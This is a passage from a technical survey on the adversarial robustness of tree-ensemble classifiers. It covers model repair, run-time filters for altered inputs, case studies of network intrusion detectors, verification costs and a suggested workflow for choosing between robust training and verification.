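A repair can affect the rest of a model, as the two stumps from the earlier sections show. Their sum is 1 below 0.4, 4 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 1 above 0.6. Suppose the score must never fall as $x$ rises. The inputs 0.5 and 0.7 violate this condition, so the left leaf of stump 2 (currently $+2$) must not exceed its right leaf (currently $-1$). The smallest change that satisfies this constraint sets both leaves to 0.5.

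The sum is now $-0.5$ below 0.4 and 2.5 everywhere else, so the model is monotonic. But enforcing one property can destroy another that the model already had. The input at 0.5 was safe at $\varepsilon=0.2$, and now an attacker can move it to 0.3 and make the score negative.

### Whether the loop ends, and at what cost

Chen and colleagues state that the loop always ends, either with a model that has the properties or with a report of failure. It ends because each constraint rules out one combination of active rules for the two inputs, and there are finitely many combinations. Their number grows exponentially with the number of rules, though, so the guarantee gives no useful limit on the running time. The loop can't fail with these five properties, since setting every value to zero satisfies all the constraints, but it may return a model that has the properties because it has learned almost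 nothing.

That didn't happen in the experiments. The table gives the share of malicious inputs detected, then the share of benign inputs flagged.

| Model | Cryptojacking sites | Twitter spam accounts | Twitter spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 100%, 0.3% | 87.0%, 2.3% | 99.0%, 1.5% |
| XGBoost's own monotonic mode | 99.8%, 0.3% | 86.7%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 1.7% |
| Loop, monotonicity | 100%, 0.3% | 83.2%, 3.2% | 96.3%, 3.5% |
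| Loop, stability | 100%, 0.3% | 86.0%, 2.1% | 92.9%, 3.3% |
| Loop, high confidence | 100%, 0.3% | 86.1%, 2.6% | 97.6%, 5.4% |
| Loop, redundancy | – | 85.5%, 3.2% | – |
| Loop, small neighbourhood | 100%, 0.3% | 83.9%, 2.5% | 97.1%, 2.8% |
| Loop, all specified properties | 100%, 3.2% | 81.6%, 2.4% | – |

The paper calls these losses moderate, but for spam links, enforcing the high-confidence property more than tripled the share of benign links flagged. Dropping the cheap features altogether reduced detection further, to 79.9%. XGBoost's built-in mode is the better choice for someone who needs only monotonicity, since it did better than the loop on both Twitter datasets.

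Chen and colleagues repaired the model after every new tree. This loop took a median of 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for the accounts and three days for the links, compared with a minute for ordinary training, even though the ensembles had at most ten trees. The same steps could start from a finished ensemble, but one with hundreds of trees would be much harder to verify from the beginning.

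A model that leaves the loop needs no further verification for the properties it was trained to have, even if the data change later. Its robust error at a given budget still needs a separate check. That check may need different software because the adjusted rules may no longer form trees. Methods such as Veritas, which pick exactly one leaf per tree, don't apply when two rules from the same tree can be active at once.

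### Checking inputs at run time

The third option is to leave the model alone and refuse suspicious inputs. A verifier can do this with a guarantee by refusing every input whose prediction could change within $\varepsilon$ (see the section on verification). This works badly for a model that has just failed verification. For the ordinary ensemble that tells 2s from 6s, the check would refuse about 89% of unaltered images at $\varepsilon=0.3$. For the ensemble trained on a proven bound, a check using the tree-by-tree bound would refuse about 4% and take 0.05 milliseconds per image.

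Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, give up the guarantee to get a filter that works on fragile models. (A 2023 version with an additional author is titled *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*.) To change the predicted class, an attack has to push the input into different leaves in enough trees. Devos et al. expected this to produce combinations of leaves that never occur in normal data. Even an ensemble of eight trees, trained on 20,600 records of California house prices, had 385,214 possible combinations, far more than the training data could contain.

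For each correctly classified training point in the predicted class, the filter counts the trees in which the input and that point reach different leaves. The smallest count is the input's score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the prediction.

The filter can fail on small ensembles. In the three-stump ensemble from the first section, an attacker can flip input 7 by moving it from (0.5, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.51). The altered input reaches the same three leaves as input 4, an ordinary member of the other class. If input 4 is among the training points, the altered input's score is zero and the filter accepts it.

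Devos and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 to 100 trees on eight datasets. They used Veritas to create three sets of attacks, one with the smallest perturbations that worked and two that allowed larger ones. Their score separated altered from normal inputs better overall than four other methods, for ordinary XGBoost models and forests as well as for GROOT forests.

A simpler filter rejects inputs for which the model's prediction is uncertain. It detected the smallest perturbations well, because these barely cross the boundary between the classes. An attacker can evade it by making the perturbation slightly larger. On a speech dataset, the average uncertainty score was 0.68 for the smallest attacks, 0.017 for normal inputs and 0.008 for the largest attacks, so predictions were less uncertain on the largest attacks than on normal inputs.

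### Delay, false alarms and informed attackers

The delay is rarely a problem. Computing the leaf-based score took 0.002 to 0.97 milliseconds per input, and preparing the training points took less than five seconds. The time grows with the number of trees and stored training points, but keeping a tenth of the points made detection only slightly worse.

False alarms are harder to manage. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more normal inputs, and Devos and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be hard to choose in practice. Their score caught more attacks than the other methods at almost every false alarm rate, but their test sets contained one attack for every two to five normal inputs. Suppose instead that one input in 1,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 90% of attacks and rejects 5% of normal inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it would stop 90 attacks and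 4,995 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

The model's owner has to weigh those false alarms against how much robust training can reduce accuracy. On web spam, the ordinary XGBoost model in the same study was 99% accurate and the GROOT forest was 80% accurate, although the median perturbation needed to fool the forest was about 60 times as large. A filter lets the owner keep the more accurate model for the inputs the filter accepts.

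The model's certificates also remain valid and its robust error stays the same, since the model hasn't changed. But the owner doesn't know how often an attacker can get past both the model and the filter. The attacks in the study targeted only the model, and Devos and colleagues concede that their method may inspire new attacks.

Such attacks would not be hard to formulate, because Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP already has a 0-or-1 variable for every leaf. One more linear constraint can require the altered input to share most of its leaves with a chosen training point. An attacker could run the solver for each training point in turn until it finds an altered input that the filter accepts. The defender could run the same search, and if it finds nothing for any stored training point of the other class, the original input is provably safe from an attacker who knows about the filter.

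## When is robust training a better choice than verifying an ordinary model?

Robust training is the better choice when tests show that an ordinary ensemble is fragile and someone could profit from exploiting it, or when every prediction in daily use needs a fast proof of robustness. In most other cases, it makes sense to verify an ordinary ensemble first, because it may already be robust enough and most robustly trained ensembles need verification anyway.

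### What decides the choice

Some owners can't retrain their model, such as a bank that bought it from a supplier or had to delete the training data. They can still verify it, because a verifier needs only the thresholds and leaf values, whereas robust training and relabelling both require training data. If the model turns out to be fragile, they can restrict its use or refuse suspicious inputs.

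Even when owners can retrain a model, some robust training methods may be too slow for their dataset. In the benchmark by Gerlach and colleagues, bound-based boosting took 47 minutes on a sample of at most 10,000 fraud records. Its training time grows with the square of the number of records, $n$, in the worst case, so 100 times as many records could take 10,000 times as long, or almost 11 months. PRAdaBoost minimises the same bound, but its time per tree grows only as $n\log n$, so it suits large datasets better.

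Robust training also needs a perturbation budget set in advance, and a budget that is too small can leave the model unprotected. If the attacker's limits are uncertain, it makes sense to first measure the smallest harmful perturbations of an ordinary model, since these give its robust error at any budget.

Verification doesn't change a model's accuracy, while robust training can reduce it by zero to about nine percentage points, depending on the dataset. The only way to find out how much is to train both kinds of model and compare them on validation data.

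The choice also depends on whether the owner needs a proof or only a model that behaves better under attack. Split-based methods such as GROOT and the four-case score don't provide a proof, because they score each split using only the training points in that node, which guarantees nothing about a new input. After training their 200-tree digit classifier with the four-case score, Chen and colleagues still had to run a verifier on each test image to find out which predictions were safe.

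The lower bound on the margin that Andriushchenko and Hein use in the training loss can also certify predictions on new inputs. Computing it means finding the worst leaf the attacker can reach in each tree and adding up the values. With 100 trees of 16 leaves each, this requires checking at most 1,600 leaves, without a solver. If the sum is positive, the prediction is safe. The bound is valid for any tree ensemble, but after ordinary training it is often too low to prove much. After bound-based training, it certifies most robust inputs, though it isn't guaranteed to certify any particular one.

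### An ordinary model that passed

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* describes a case where verification was enough. The study used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. Each record summarises one connection, or flow, in 82 numbers. The task was to separate normal traffic from six families of attack, including denial of service, port scans and password guessing.

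The XGBoost detector had 300 trees of depth 8 and was trained in the ordinary way. The study tested no defences. With an alarm threshold that allowed false alarms on about 1% of normal flows, the detector caught 99.99% of unaltered attack flows.

The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features. These describe the packets the attacker's own machine sends, such as their number, their sizes and the gaps between them, along with totals for the whole flow. The other 40 stayed fixed. They include the server's responses, counts of TCP flags (control bits in each packet) and the initial window sizes (how much data each side is ready to receive).

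The perturbation budget applies to features on a logarithmic scale, so it limits the factor by which a feature can change. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the attacker can roughly double or halve a typical feature. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attacker can multiply or divide a typical feature by 5, so a packet count of 100 could rise to about 500 or fall to about 20. The study treats the larger budget as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

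For each altered flow, a MILP solver searched for any permitted change that would lower the detector's score below the alarm threshold. If none existed, the detection counted as certified.

| Model | Certified detection, ε = 0.2 | Certified detection, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3–99.7% |
| Random forest | 99.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.3% |

The results are ranges because the solver left some flows undecided. The study repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data and checked up to 1,032 flows in each, so the range for XGBoost at $\varepsilon=0.5$ corresponds to about 20 undecided flows out of roughly 5,000.

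These averages could hide a weakness in a small family. Each split had only 32 web attacks. If the 0.7% of flows without a certificate were all web attacks, more than a fifth of that family would be uncertified.

The proposed explanation for the robustness is that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker can't change, but the study did not verify this. One test would be to train a second detector on only the 40 fixed features. If it were almost as accurate as the first, it would be the better choice, since this attacker couldn't influence it.

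The certificate depends heavily on that list of fixed features. An attacker who builds packets by hand can set some TCP flags and the window size on their own side, and the certificate doesn't cover those changes. The owner could add these features to the list of those the attacker can change and run the solver again without retraining the model.

In another respect, the test was stricter than necessary. The solver kept packet counts whole and minimums below maximums, but it apparently didn't enforce every relation between features, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. It therefore also considered flows that no real traffic could produce. The proof still covers all real flows, but some of the evasions the solver found may be impossible in practice.

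The certificate also covers only known kinds of attack, so an owner who is mainly worried about new ones needs a different test. When the study retrained XGBoost without one attack family, the detector caught on average 40.2% of the flows from the missing family, and only 4% when that family was password guessing. The random forest caught 76.2% on average, although the two models were about equally robust to altered versions of known attacks.

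### An ordinary model that failed

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, found the opposite on another network traffic dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2. They also used ordinary XGBoost, with 100 trees, and it detected 99.9% of unaltered attack flows. When they moved each attack flow 20% of the way towards the average normal flow, changing 23 of the 29 features, it detected only 45.1%.

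This attack requires only a rough idea of what normal traffic looks like, with no search or queries to the model, so a real attacker could do at least as well. Detection was about 95% at 10% of the way, fell to 53% at 15%, and rose to about 70% at 40% (calculated from the F1 scores and false-alarm rate). An attacker who can go 40% of the way can also stop at 20%, so the later rise doesn't mean that the model resists larger changes.

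The two studies don't form a controlled comparison, because their data, attacks and definitions of $\varepsilon$ all differ. But the results fit the explanation above, since the attacker could change 51% of the features in the first study and 79% in the second. Atif and Ali had also removed the server's TCP flags and both window sizes from the model, and features of this kind may have protected the first detector.

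Removing these three features helped the model detect attacks on a different network. When trained on this network and tested on another, the model with the features caught 1.5% of attacks, while the model without them caught 87%, though it also flagged 27% of normal traffic. Features that an attacker can't change may therefore merely identify the network where the data was recorded. If a certificate relies on such features, the detector could be provably robust on one network but miss nearly all attacks on another.

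An attack that takes little compute was enough to reject this model, so a week of solver time would have added little. But passing a weak attack is not a reason to skip verification. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ordinary XGBoost on phishing addresses had an accuracy of 98.1% without an attack. Its accuracy averaged 98.0% under ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes to the input, and 36.2% under Square Attack. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps didn't help, because an input with a small change usually reaches the same leaves, so the output doesn't change.

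### How long verification takes

Chen and colleagues' digit classifier gives a sense of scale. At 12.6 seconds per image, merging takes 35 hours for 10,000 images. At about ten minutes per image, the MILP takes 69 days. The table applies the same calculation to their average times for other datasets, for ensembles with ordinary and with four-case training. (It uses the unrounded MILP time for MNIST, 615 seconds.)

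| Dataset | Ordinary, merging | Ordinary, MILP | Four-case, merging | Four-case, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 s | 2 min | 10 s | 1.5 min |
| Web spam | 1.1 hours | 5.5 days | 1.0 hour | 9.7 days |
| MNIST, ten digits | 14 hours | 42 days | 35 hours | 71 days |
| HIGGS | 3.6 hours | 472 days | 3.9 hours | 410 days |

Split-based training doesn't reliably make verification faster. On MNIST, both methods took longer for the robust ensemble than for the ordinary one.

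These times can be shortened in three ways. Merging ran ten rounds of binary search per image to find a distance, but checking a fixed perturbation budget takes only one, which would cut 35 hours to about 3.5 if all rounds take equally long. The yes-or-no version of the MILP is also much faster, although it still took 5.5 days for Andriushchenko and Hein's ten-digit model. Finally, inputs can be verified in parallel, so 70 machines could finish 69 days of work in about a day.

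The owner may not need to check 10,000 inputs either, since a random sample of 1,000 usually gives the certified share to within three percentage points. Merging would take 3.5 hours on that sample, and the MILP would take a week. But tuning can require many more checks. Comparing 50 candidate models on 200 inputs each takes 10,000 checks, not counting the final model's test.

Proving robustness for live predictions takes far more computing power. A service that makes 100,000 predictions a day would need about 15 machines to verify them all by merging, at 12.6 seconds per input, or almost 700 to verify them with the MILP, at ten minutes per input. The tree-by-tree bound took about half a millisecond per image on Andriushchenko and Hein's ten-digit model, so one machine could check a day's predictions in under a minute. For such a service, bound-based training is the obvious method to try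 first, if its clean accuracy is acceptable.

### The case against each approach

Robust training defends against attacks, but it can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. If it raises the error rate on those inputs by two percentage points, a service that handles a million payments a day will make 20,000 more mistakes a day, even if no one attacks it.

This objection is hard to answer when nobody gains from a wrong prediction. A blood test can contain measurement errors, but no one chooses the worst possible error for each patient, and random changes usually do much less harm than chosen ones. In the intrusion study, a neural network still detected 96.7% of attack flows after random changes at $\varepsilon=0.5$, but only 18.7% after changes found by a search.

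When someone gains from fooling the model, the number of past attacks is a poor guide to the future. Fraudsters repeat and share methods that work, so a weakness exploited in one payment in 10,000 this month may be exploited in many more next month. The break-even share of attacks can also be very low. It was about one input in 290 for the digits 2 and 6. For cod-rna it was between 15% and 18%, depending on which of Andriushchenko and Hein's two robust errors for the ordinary model is correct, so the objection that attacks are rare is much stronger there.

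The case against relying on verification is simpler: it leaves a fragile model fragile, however much the owner spends on solvers.

But without verification, the owner wouldn't know whether robust training was necessary or whether it had worked. The intrusion detector didn't need robust training against the attacker in that study. On one traffic-sign task, the four-case score made the ensemble less robust, and nobody could have learned this from the training scores. Gerlach and colleagues also found that tuning ordinary models for robustness was sometimes enough, without robust training. The objection to verification is therefore strong only if the owner does nothing about a bad result.

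### An order of work

The steps below are in a similar order to Gerlach and colleagues' experiments, except that the budget is based on what attackers can do. An owner who needs a proof for every live prediction can go straight from step 1 to bound-based training in step 5.

1. **Define the budget.** List the features an attacker can change, in which direction and by how much, in original units such as dollars or bytes. Set the highest acceptable clean error and robust error before seeing any results, and note the error of a constant predictor.
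2. **Train and tune an ordinary ensemble.** Choose the depth and number of trees by clean and robust error together, using a small validation sample. Also train a model without the features an attacker can change. If it is accurate enough, no further check against this attacker is necessary.
3. **Attack the ordinary ensemble.** Use a search that works on step-shaped outputs, such as Square Attack or one that tries values on either side of the trees' thresholds. If the attack alone pushes the robust error above the limit, go to step 5.
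4. **Verify what is left.** Compute the tree-by-tree bound first, then run merging, Veritas or a MILP solver on the inputs that remain undecided. Report the proven, vulnerable and undecided inputs separately. If the model meets the limit even when every undecided input counts as an error, keep it.
5. **Retrain or repair.** If the model can't meet the limit, retrain it on a proven bound, or with a split-based method if that costs too much time or accuracy. Relabelling the leaves is a quicker alternative if the existing splits are good enough.
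6. **Verify the new model.** Use test inputs that played no part in tuning, and check how many members of the rarer class it still detects. Repeat this step after every retraining, and whenever the attacker's limits change.
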